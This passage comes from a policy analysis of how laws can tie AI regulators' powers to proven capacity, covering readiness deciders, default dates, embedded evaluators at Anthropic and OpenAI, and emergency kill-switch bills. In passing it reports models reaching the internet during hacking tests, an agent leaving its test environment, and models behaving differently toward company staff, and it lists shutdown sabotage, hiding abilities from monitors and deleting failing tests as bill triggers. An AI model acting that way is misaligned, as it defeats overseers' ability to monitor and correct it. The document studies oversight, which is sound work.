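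The full Parliament agreed by 569 votes to 45 (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). National governments in the Council also rejected the trigger, according to A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026). The fixed dates in the final law match the Commission's backstop dates (Council of the EU, *Artificial Intelligence*).

Lawmakers therefore gave up only the chance of an earlier start, and in exchange companies know exactly how long they have to prepare. If the standards had arrived in December 2026 and the Commission had made its decision in January 2027, the rules for stand-alone systems would have begun in July 2027, about five months before the fixed date.

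This is a good argument against floating dates for companies' duties, because a company may have to redesign a product before a duty begins. It is weaker against floating dates for an agency's powers, because a developer needs far less time to prepare for an inspection and the law can give it notice, such as the audit law's 180 days. Still, nobody proposed a floating date for the agency's powers in this case. Christoph notes that the delay did not change the AI Office's own enforcement date, even though the Commission estimated that the office and its related new tasks would need 53 full-time staff, only 15 of whom could be redeployed.

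### Five possible deciders

The SEC and the ECB each had some stake in whether an agency was judged ready, and the senators had a goal other than finding out whether it was. A legislature setting a capacity condition for AI regulators could assign the decision about readiness to one of several other parties or divide it among them.

| Decider | Expertise | Independence | How someone could obstruct it |
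|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Low, though it can call experts | Independent of the agency, but open to lobbying | A minority blocks the vote, or leaders never schedule it |
| Minister | Moderate, but often drawn from the agency itself | Low, because the minister may answer for the agency or be courting developers | The minister leaves the decision unsigned |
| Audit office | High on budgets, staff and procedures, low on AI models | High | The legislature cuts its budget, or the agency withholds records |
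| Independent panel | High if the law sets qualifications | Depends on who appoints the members and where they used to work | The government leaves seats empty or fills them with allies |
| Court | Low, and dependent on expert witnesses | High | A company appeals for as long as it can |

An independent panel is the best choice for judging technical tests, but many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer or hope to. The law could bar members from owning shares in AI companies and from joining one for two years after they serve. It should also let the panel decide with some seats vacant, since a government could otherwise block decisions by leaving seats unfilled.

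An audit office is better suited to checking security and staffing, and it can do this without controlling the regulator's powers. For the Treasury OIG's *Review of CFPB Implementation Planning Activities*, inspectors examined a new agency's preparations but had no say in when its powers began. An audit office that only publishes its findings is a poor target for anyone trying to obstruct the regulator, because influencing it gives nobody a veto.

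American constitutional law also limits who can declare an agency ready. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that a single chamber of Congress could not veto an executive decision, and in 1986 it ruled that the head of GAO, Congress's auditor, could not hold executive powers because Congress can remove him. Courts might therefore strike down a law that let the Senate alone or GAO declare an AI agency ready. GAO could still test the agency and report to an official who makes the decision.

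Courts are most useful after the decision, when they can check that the decision-maker followed the law. If a company's appeal automatically suspended the power, an appeal that took eighteen months would shield several generations of models from inspection, even if the company lost. The law could instead let the power take effect during an appeal unless a judge found that the company would suffer serious, irreversible harm. A company could often show such harm if it objected to the agency copying its weights, but rarely if it objected to a test through an interface.

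### When a default date is the better rule

A default date means that opponents of an agency's powers, rather than supporters, have to act. Under the CFPB's law, 41 senators could block the new powers by refusing to vote. If the powers had begun on a set date regardless, opponents would have had to pass a law through both chambers and get the president to sign it.

The danger is that nobody stops an agency that really is unready. Let *r* be the chance that the agency is ready on the date, *G* the yearly gain from giving the power to a ready agency, and *L* the yearly loss from giving it to an unready one. If nobody makes a decision, a readiness finding withholds the power and a default date grants it. The default date is the better rule when

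*r·G* > (1 − *r*)·*L*, or *r* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

Whether a default date makes sense depends heavily on the power, as the invented figures from the earlier model show. An agency that handles 80% of serious problems and has a 5% chance of leaking the weights gains $1 billion a year from holding copies of them. One that handles 40% and has a 20% chance of leaking them loses $7 billion (5 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 40 − 1). A default date for holding copies is therefore the better rule only if the agency is more than 87.5% likely to be ready. Inspection on the developer's premises brings a net gain even if the agency handles only 40% of problems, so that power can begin on a set date.

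This calculation assumes that inaction is equally likely under both rules, and it probably isn't. Developers have the money and the motive to show that an agency is unready, so its unreadiness is unlikely to go unnoticed when a default date arrives. Nobody has a comparable incentive to pay for proof that the agency is ready. This is another advantage of default dates, though the decider will also hear many weak claims of unreadiness.

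If the decider can postpone a default date without limit, it effectively keeps a veto. Each postponement should therefore last a fixed time, say six months, and require a new failed test. Suppose a ready agency has an independent 20% chance of failing each test. Its chance of failing four in a row, and so waiting two years, is 0.16% (0.2⁴). If the decider could renew the first postponement without a new test, a single failure might be enough to cause the same two-year delay.

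### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof matters most for middling agencies. In the test with twenty planted faults, an agency that has to prove itself ready must find at least 16. If the law instead puts the burden on whoever wants delay, it might postpone the agency's power only if the agency found 11 or fewer.

| Share of faults the agency finds | Chance the power begins if the agency must prove it is ready | Chance the power begins if others must prove it is not |
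|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | Over 99% |
| 80% | 63% | 99% |
| 60% | 5% | 60% |

Moving the burden of proof greatly helps an agency that finds 80% of faults, but hardly helps one that finds 90%. It also allows most agencies that find only 60% to qualify. That is acceptable for a power that does little harm when a weak agency uses it, such as testing through an interface. To hold copies of model weights, an agency should have to prove that its defences work, regardless of who is asking for delay.

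A company that wants delay may also hold the evidence about whether the agency is ready. If a developer says that an agency's inspectors mishandled its files, the agency and the decider need to see the developer's access logs. A developer that won't provide them should not be able to rely on the claim.

### Money and published criteria

Opponents who can't block an agency's powers can try to make it unready by cutting its budget, then cite the resulting vacancies as proof. Guaranteed funding makes this harder. The CFPB gets its money from the Federal Reserve rather than from annual congressional appropriations. According to Thorson and Coleman, the team setting up the bureau requested $18.4 million in August 2010 and another $14.37 million that December. This funding arrangement let the bureau hire examiners while senators were blocking its director, and it helps explain why those senators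 wanted control of its budget.

Public companies fund the audit board through fees that vary with their market value. In 2003 about 62% of those charged would pay $1,000 or less, while the largest thousand would pay about 87% of the total. No single payer had much influence, and the audit firms that the board inspected paid only the costs of processing their applications and reports. An AI agency would find this hard to copy. If five frontier developers paid equal shares, each would provide a fifth of the budget, and the agency would suffer if one left or refused to pay. A small charge on all large purchases of AI computing would spread the cost more widely.

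Guaranteed funding protects an agency from legislators who do nothing, but not from a hostile director or a majority prepared to change the law. In February 2025 the CFPB's acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would not take its next quarterly payment. Later that year Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half.

Published criteria limit what whoever judges an agency's readiness can demand. Senators can refuse to confirm a nominee for any reason, so they were free to ask for a different kind of bureau. The ECB's clause named staff, reporting procedures and cooperation with national supervisors, so critics had specific things to check. The audit law required only organisation and "capacity", so outsiders had little basis for disputing the SEC's judgment.

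Whoever decides whether an AI agency is ready could publish the types of fault, the pass marks and the security level in advance while keeping the test cases secret. The criteria would need regular updates, and a hostile decider could use each update to make them harder to meet. Fixing the criteria six months before a review would prevent that, though some would be out of date by the time of the review.

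## Using auditors, laboratories and company premises instead

Judging whether an agency is ready takes time, even when the decision-maker is fair and the criteria are published. A legislature could avoid the wait by granting the power now and letting the agency rely on outside capacity, meaning expertise or secure facilities that it uses but does not own. This capacity could come from experts the agency appoints, government-funded laboratories, evaluators placed inside AI companies, or licensed private regulators.

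### Experts appointed by the regulator

EU law already provides for this option. Under Article 68 of the AI Act, the Commission selects up to 60 members for the Scientific Panel, who must be independent of AI companies and declare their interests publicly. When the AI Office appoints some of them to evaluate a model, they get whatever access the office can demand, and a company that refuses them access risks a fine.

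Public money pays for the panel's work. Its members report to the Commission and owe it confidentiality, so the Commission could suppress a finding it disliked. Most of them also have other jobs. If all 60 gave 20 days a year, they would add the equivalent of five or six full-time staff to a unit of about 36. The panel is a useful source of virologists and statisticians for hard cases, but the office still has to choose the models, run the tests and turn a finding into an order that withstands a court challenge.

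### Federally funded laboratories

The American government pays several private non-profit organisations and universities to run research centres that work almost entirely for it. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to appoint such centres to check the classified tests under Executive Order 14409. It names four candidates, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. The candidates already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The government already uses outside assessors to examine cloud services.

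These centres are more independent of AI companies than of the government. The National Security Agency, whose judgement they would be checking, belongs to the Defense Department and sponsors the centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. The government could also classify an embarrassing finding. A laboratory could more easily catch an honest mistake in the NSA's tests than expose a deliberate one.

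Laboratories can store a copy of a model's weights securely, which few other outsiders can do. An agency that used a laboratory would still need its own staff to decide what to test and to interpret the results.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside frontier AI companies with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the non-profit evaluator METR had begun to get such access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have desks and equipment at Anthropic.

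Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions. Amodei ruled out redacting a finding merely because it was unfavourable. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it takes no payment for this work, although companies let it use their models for free. METR can afford to work unpaid because it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, as it announced in August. That is about seven times the yearly budget of the American government's testing centre.

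OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" too. On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms vary. The table draws on the assessors' announcements and on *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which quotes several of them.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developers' controls, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
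| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December, without payment |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

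Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on any request for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It can report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee is independent of the company's managers but is not a public authority.

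Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who runs another safety research group, says that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

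These pilots deserve some credit, because OpenAI ran them voluntarily and they reach parts of development that ordinary testing misses. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo stands to gain from more embedded work, but its argument seems right if a model can do harm before its release.

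The harder criticism is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, which is one reason Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* A law could fix this by giving the agency a right to inspect the company. The agency could then send in METR's staff under that right and receive their full report, and the company could no longer end the arrangement at will.

Gyges also objects that METR is too close to the industry, which a legal right of access would not change. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared centre that hosts some of those employees. In Krywko's article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Lilian Edwards, a retired law professor, calls embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician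 who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, shares that worry. Yet he also thinks auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents can be as useless as none. Rotating evaluators between companies every year would loosen friendships, but each new team would need months to learn how a company works.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports with different amounts of access, so comparing the reviews gives a rough idea of what closer access adds. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the August report, without employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

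Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the assessment's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even with this modest access, they were able to correct an impression that an agency would have formed from public documents alone.

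Two weeks later METR published work based on much closer access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it cited its expectations for future models rather than anything it had observed.

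Here Anthropic did use its right to redact, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were aimed at information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and METR's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. Another expert might have read it differently, but outsiders cannot examine it. The two reviews covered different risks, so the comparison is imperfect, but METR learned more from the closer access and could show the public a smaller share of its reasons.

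The company may also learn from preparing for a review. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the internet during hacking tests, but missed some. It found the missing ones in August while collecting transcripts to send to METR, and they included its fourth incident.

An outside evaluator cannot supply knowledge that nobody has. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that a model may have learned in training to do well on the tests. She worries that it is too early to talk of "auditing". An agency that hires METR to answer this question gets a careful and useful judgement from well-informed people, but it should not rely on the result as it would on a bank's audited accounts.

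### Auditors under the White House Accord

The American government is about to rely on auditors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Both deadlines are for carrying out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September.

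The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. It is also unclear who counts as an auditor. Anthropic describes the pledge as one to work with "auditors or evaluators". OpenAI presents its November pilots as a way of keeping the pledge, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. If so, a six-week study by people the company approved might be enough to keep it. No agency has to check the auditor's work, and a company that missed the deadline would be embarrassed but not fined.

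Demand for evaluators may also exceed supply. Six evaluators at each of the six companies would make 36, as many people as the EU's whole evaluation unit. Even six is a small team by the standard of Chiodo, who argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand.

Ziosi and colleagues address the same shortage in California. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment in November, they advise the state to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" so that somebody can verify what companies disclose under SB 53. They also want the government to receive enough information about serious incidents and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. One of the writers works for Transluce, which would benefit from a larger market for evaluation, but that hardly weakens the advice.

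The career moves of the report's contributors illustrate how few such experts there are. Since finishing their work on it, one contributor has joined Anthropic, and an adviser, Dean Ball, has joined OpenAI. Another contributor has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, so the state can sometimes recruit these experts despite competition from AI companies.

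### Licensed private regulators

Ball had proposed going further in 2025 and leaving the oversight itself to several private bodies, which the government would authorise and supervise. Developers could choose whether to join one. If the body certified that a member met a heightened standard of care, people harmed by a customer's misuse of that member's models could no longer sue the developer in tort, the branch of law that covers compensation for injury and damage.

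Ball thinks that a central regulator would adapt too slowly and that competing bodies could try different technical standards and ways of checking compliance. A private body could also let developers pool their safety research, which antitrust law may discourage them from doing directly. These are real advantages if nobody yet knows how to regulate AI well.

As with accredited agencies, developers would be tempted to pick the most lenient body. Ball includes safeguards against this, but they work only if the government can recognise leniency. Suppose one body finds 90% of serious faults and another finds 60%. Both issue certificates, and the second is cheaper and quicker. An agency that reads only certificates will see no difference until something goes wrong, and by then the victims will have lost their right to sue. The proposal therefore replaces one check on developers with another, which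 is a bad trade if the agency is weak.

A developer that expects to win its lawsuits may also stay out. Voluntary inspection cannot replace compulsory inspection, because the company with the most to hide could refuse to take part.

| Arrangement | What the outsiders see | Who pays | Who can hold back a finding | What the agency must still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Scientific Panel | Whatever the AI Office can demand | The public | The Commission | Choose cases, run tests, issue orders |
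| Federally funded laboratories | Classified tests and standards | The Defense Department | The government, by classifying it | Decide what to test and make the final decision |
| METR at Anthropic | Most of what the company's risk teams see | METR's donors | Anthropic, through redactions | Obtain the full evidence and act on it |
| OpenAI's assessors | Selected models, records and staff | Varies; Transluce is unpaid and OpenAI covers its computing | OpenAI, through redactions and limits on publication | The same, and examine what lies outside the agreed scope |
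| Private regulators | Whatever members agree to show | Presumably the developers | The private body and its members | Authorise, supervise and, if necessary, close the body |

### Judging work the agency cannot do

An agency that lacks the skill to test models may also be unable to tell a good tester from a bad one. It could then have formal authority over work it cannot assess, as bank regulators did under Basel II.

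The objection is only partly right, because checking work can be easier than doing it. An agency can pay a university to prepare the same kind of planted-fault test that the agency itself would have to pass, and give it to auditors. Because the faults are known in advance, the agency can tell whether the auditors have found them, even if it could not find them itself.

An agency can also give the same model to two auditors without telling either about the other. If each independently finds 70% of faults, they will disagree about 42% of faulty models (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) and both will miss the fault in another 9%. When they disagree, the agency knows that one of them has made a mistake, even if it can't tell which.

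An agency can catch careless auditing by repeating a few reviews. Suppose an auditor completes 40 reviews in a year and botches four. If the agency repeats five at random, it has a 43% chance of picking at least one botched review, and if it repeats 15, the chance is 86%. Rereading part of the evidence takes even less work. Reading a tenth of the records from 40 full evaluations would take about 4,000 hours, a little more than two people's work for a year.

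However, these checks all eventually need an expert to settle the disagreement between the two auditors, recognise a botched review on rereading it, or notice that the planted faults have become too easy. The objection therefore rules out an agency with no technical staff, but not one with a dozen good technical staff who supervise a hundred people elsewhere.

### What an agency cannot contract out

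An agency that uses outsiders for most of its work still has to keep some functions for itself:

- choosing the questions, and changing them when models change
- selecting evaluators and checking who pays them and where they used to work
- reading unredacted evidence and repeating part of the tests
- receiving incident reports and tips directly, without an evaluator or company in between
- guarding the files that all this produces
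- deciding what to do about a finding, and defending the decision in court

Redactions are one reason the agency has to read the evidence itself. Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one", and a private evaluator has little leverage to dispute them. An agency could demand the full text and let the company keep only real secrets from the public. But it would need someone who can tell whether publishing a chart of training efficiency, for example, would help a competitor.

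Contracting out doesn't remove the need for security either, because outsiders are also targets. In 2026, attackers stole a METR key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems. METR believes nobody reached sensitive information. If the agency sends an evaluator into a company, it has to check the evaluator's defences as carefully as its own.

The agency also needs a plan for replacing an evaluator. METR could lose its donors, and Goodfire could have lost its independence this year. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A contract can require an evaluator to give notice and hand over its records, but only the agency's own staff can continue the work until the agency finds a replacement.

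Such a core is enough for an agency to begin testing models through an interface and examining them on the developer's premises, where useful inspection requires less capacity. It helps less with compute monitoring, because tracing shell companies requires customs records and legal powers that contractors seldom have. It does not qualify an agency to hold copies of model weights unless a laboratory with proven defences stores them.

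### The same blind spot in every review

If there are few evaluators, the same people will examine several companies using the same methods. This lets them compare companies, much as bank supervisors compare banks. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for example, several developers gave one evaluator access to their best internal models. But the same mistake can also appear in every review.

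Suppose five developers' models all have a new kind of deception, and any given evaluator has a 30% chance of being unable to detect it. If one evaluator reviews all five models, the chance that every review misses the deception is 30%. If a different evaluator reviews each model, and their blind spots are unrelated, the chance is about 0.2% (0.3⁵). Both arrangements miss the same number of cases on average, but with five evaluators at least one will almost certainly find the deception and report it, and the other developers can then check their own models for it.

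Hiring more evaluators helps much less if they share their methods. Let *s* be the share of faults that every evaluator misses for the same reason, and *m* the chance that each of them separately misses one of the rest. The chance that three evaluators all miss a fault is

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*³

If *s* is 0.2 and *m* is 0.125, one evaluator misses 30% of faults and three together still miss just over 20%. If their mistakes were unrelated, the three would miss only 2.7%.

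This has happened on a small scale. All four of Anthropic's incidents came from test environments that one partner had built, so a single misconfiguration could mislead several generations of models and everyone who trusted the results. In a subtler example, Krywko reports that Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying the user, and found that they tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously. The effects were small on average, but newer models' visible reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the user. An evaluator working at a company desk on a company account may look like an employee to the model, and this would affect every embedded evaluator at once.

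An agency can reduce the risk by paying for a variety of evaluators and tests. It could reserve a fifth of its evaluation budget for teams that have never worked with the main evaluator and must design their own tests, and it could keep a set of questions that no contractor has seen. Some of these teams will be worse than METR, and most of their reports will contain nothing new. A legislature that judged them by the number of faults they found would probably cut their funding first.

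## A staged schedule worked through

The schedule below illustrates how a single law can combine planted faults, security checks, default dates and outside evaluators. It is not a recommendation, and its dates and pass marks are invented. An independent panel judges the technical tests, an audit office reports on security and staffing, and every default date counts from the day the law takes effect.

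| Stage | Entry test | Who decides | Default date | A pass lasts | Meanwhile the agency may |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Documents and incident reports | None | Nobody | Day one | No expiry | Not applicable |
| 1. Testing through an interface | Find 16 of 20 planted faults, with at most 2 false alarms on 20 clean models | Panel | 6 months | 6 months | Test models with public weights and any that developers volunteer |
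| 2. Compute reports and inspections | Trace planted customers who rent chips through shell companies, and find missing chips in a staged inspection | Panel | 12 months | 12 months | Make operators keep records, and check public sources |
| 3. Weight examination on company premises | Find faults that appear only in fine-tuning or internal activity; show that inspectors are vetted and leavers' accounts closed | Panel, after the audit office reports | 12 months | 6 months | Practise on public weights |
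| 4. Custody of weights (holding a copy) | Withstand ten hired break-ins, and show why stage 3 is not enough | Panel and minister must both agree | None | 6 months, and 30 days for each copy | Use stage 3 |

At stages 1 to 3, an agency that passes early can start using the power early. A middling result lets the power begin on the default date, and only a clear failure, such as finding 11 faults or fewer at stage 1, postpones it by six months. When a pass expires, the panel must retest the agency, but the power continues even if the panel does not. Custody, however, requires a current pass, and an agency without one must delete its copies.

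The agency can qualify for stage 2 without passing stage 1, but stage 3 builds on stage 1. The agency may never need custody if inspectors can answer their questions at the developer's office. None of the stages lets the agency block a release. Another body could keep that power for the first year, as with the European Central Bank.

Operators have to keep records from day one, so a slow start at stage 2 delays the inspection of a training run but doesn't destroy the evidence. The agency can also practise for stage 3 on open-weight models, which it can run without any developer's permission. The Next Web reports that in July the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which developers ranked above two leading American models on a coding leaderboard. A model this capable would give the agency realistic practice, though just loading it at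 two bytes per weight would take about forty H200 chips, a considerable expense for a small agency.

The tests take up staff time. If stages 1 and 3 each need 1,000 hours of reading twice a year, the tests take 4,000 hours a year, or about 6% of the working time of a 36-person unit. For a 12-person unit, the share would be almost a fifth, which may be too much.

### Where the EU's office would stand

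The AI Office is already using stage 0, through its August requests for information and its channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

The office has had the legal power for stage 1 since 2 August 2026, later than the schedule would have given it. If the schedule had started when companies' duties began, in August 2025, the default date for testing would have been 2 February 2026, and the office would have had a right of access during the months when it struggled to see Anthropic's Mythos. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gained access to Mythos 5 in September, three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners.

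At stage 3 the office's powers are wider than the AI Act alone suggests. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out how evaluations work, explicitly lists access to weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access the company's own employees have. A company could still argue in court that the regulation goes further than the Act allows, but its case is weaker than before.

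The regulation also lets the Commission make a company switch off any logging that would track the Commission's inspectors. This prevents developers from learning which tests the agency runs. It also removes the evidence of whether an inspector had copied something, so the Commission would need to keep its own logs and let an outsider check them.

The Commission must assess an outside expert's security before appointing them, and it can end the appointment if that security lapses. This is close to a capacity condition, but the regulation sets no such test for the Commission's own staff.

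The office is still working out how to use this access. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invites experts to a workshop in January 2027 on placing evaluators inside companies. Its questions include which qualifications evaluators need, how long they should stay and when a company may redact their findings. Martino Lena (2026) reports in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that Hungary has proposed sending in EU safety teams. She argues that access is not enough while companies decide what counts as safe and when to stop testing. A stage 1 test could check for this by including a developer's report whose tests ended too early.

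### Where Britain's institute would stand

AISI would probably pass the technical part of stage 1, but it lacks even the stage 0 powers, which require no capacity. No British law requires developers to report incidents to AISI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also found a lack of controls on models that companies use only internally.

A law looks less likely than it did in November. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for compulsory independent testing, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He warned that if Britain regulated alone, it could lose access to technology developed overseas. That risk is real at stages 1 and 3, but it is a weaker objection to incident reports, which require little of a company. Voluntary access isn't secure either, since AISI lost it for 17 days this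 autumn at the White House's request.

Under the schedule, the nine-week pause in AISI's riskiest tests would count as a suspension of one activity, and AISI could have continued the rest of its testing.

| Stage | EU AI Office | AISI | Facts needed to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Has the power and uses it | Relies on what companies volunteer | None |
| 1 | Has the power, readiness unproven | No power, skills probably sufficient | How many planted faults each finds, its false alarms, and an outside test of AISI's new controls |
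| 2 | Can ask developers about compute, but the Act doesn't make operators register clusters | No power | Whether either has staff who can trace shell companies |
| 3 | Has the power, still consulting on methods | No power | How many staff can fine-tune and probe a model, and how each agency controls their accounts |
| 4 | Unclear whether "access to model weights" includes a copy | No power | What kind of attacker its defences can stop |

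Most of the missing facts are test results, which an agency could publish without revealing the test cases. But a published security weakness would help an attacker, so an audit office might have to report the security level to legislators in private.

### Emergency powers and the kill switch bill

Suppose an agency has just failed the stage 3 test when a commercially available model begins breaking into hospital computer systems. Refusing the agency access to the model for six months would be absurd. But an emergency exception without limits would let the agency avoid the test indefinitely.

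The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a US House bill now before Congress, covers emergencies, though it concerns shutting models down more than examining them. It would require large developers to keep the ability to stop their models and to report certain incidents within 15 days. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, could order a company to cut off users or shut a model down. The Secretary would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

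Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. At the end of November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends in early January, after which its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. He joins the House Democratic leadership in January, which should help a second attempt.

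Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that such proposals leave it unclear who pulls the trigger, what it shuts off and when that is justified. The kill switch bill does say who decides and what they can switch off, but it is much less clear about when. The department can issue an order only after a "covered incident" has occurred, outside structured testing. There are four kinds:

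- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- a model's unintended conduct kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- a model hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

A department can establish deaths and damage without knowing much about AI. Deciding whether a model hid an ability or merely failed a task takes the skills tested at stages 1 and 3, and the bill doesn't require CISA to show that it has them. The unintended-goal trigger is also so broad that it could cover a coding model that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program.

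In another respect, the trigger is too narrow. Even if tests show that a model on sale would help someone make a nerve agent, the department has to wait for a covered incident. Broadband Breakfast also points out that the breach at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill appeared, began inside a test. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that an agent that has left its test environment is no longer in a test, but a law inspired by that breach should not depend on winning this argument.

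The EU has an emergency power that can apply earlier. Under its July regulation, the European Commission can order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, when there is a risk of serious damage and a first look suggests the company has broken the AI Act. The Commission doesn't have to wait for harm, but it can't use this power against a dangerous model whose developer seems to have followed the rules.

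### How long an emergency order should last

Neither the American bill nor the European regulation sets an expiry date for an emergency order. Under the bill, a company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the department doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. A department without the time or expertise to review its own order would therefore leave the model switched off. The company can also go to a federal appeals court.

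An order needs stronger evidence the longer it lasts. Suppose that switching off a widely used model costs its customers $500 million a day, and would avert $20 billion of harm if the model is dangerous. A three-day stop costs $1.5 billion, so it is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 7.5%. A thirty-day stop costs $15 billion, so it is worthwhile only if that chance is above 75%.

The schedule could therefore let an unready agency order a stop, or enter a developer's premises, for 72 hours. An extension to 30 days would need the agreement of a judge and two members of the panel, and a second extension would need the legislature's approval. The agency would have to take the ordinary entry test within three months of using any emergency power. Emergency powers would never include custody, because a hurried agency is especially likely to lose a copy and the loss would outlast the emergency.

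The agency would also need help within hours, so it should arrange that help in advance. The European Commission can keep a standing list of independent experts and appoint from it without a further selection procedure. In the United States, a companion proposal would have the Commerce Department accredit auditors for the most powerful models, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (July 2026). Those auditors could advise CISA, as long as the company under investigation was not their client.

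A large developer might also find it cheaper to defy an emergency order than to obey it. The bill caps the fine for defiance at $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year, and a company whose model brings in more than that would lose more revenue by shutting it down. The government could still ask a court to enforce the order, and most companies would hesitate to defy it openly, but a fine tied to revenue would be a better deterrent.

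### When an agency declines

An agency that has passed its capacity assessment can later lose its best people, suffer a breach or have its director removed. The law can then suspend the agency's power, move it to another body or require outside help.

The model used earlier allows a rough comparison for weight examination on company premises. This power is worth 5*q* − 1.2 a year, in billions of dollars, where *q* is the share of serious problems the agency catches and handles. Suppose departures cut *q* from 0.8 to 0.4 and the agency doesn't recover by itself. Borrowed experts would raise *q* to 0.6. A different body would reach 0.7, but only after six months without inspections.

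| Response | First year | Three years |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the power alone | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Suspend it | 0 | 0 |
| Require outside help | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| Move it to another body | 1.15 | 5.75 |

Outside help is the best response at first, but transferring the power becomes better if the decline is permanent. Suspension is the worst response, since even a weakened agency does some good on the developer's premises. The yearly value of custody is 5*q* − 3, so custody by the weakened agency loses $1 billion a year, and borrowed experts only raise that value to zero. Custody should therefore lapse immediately.

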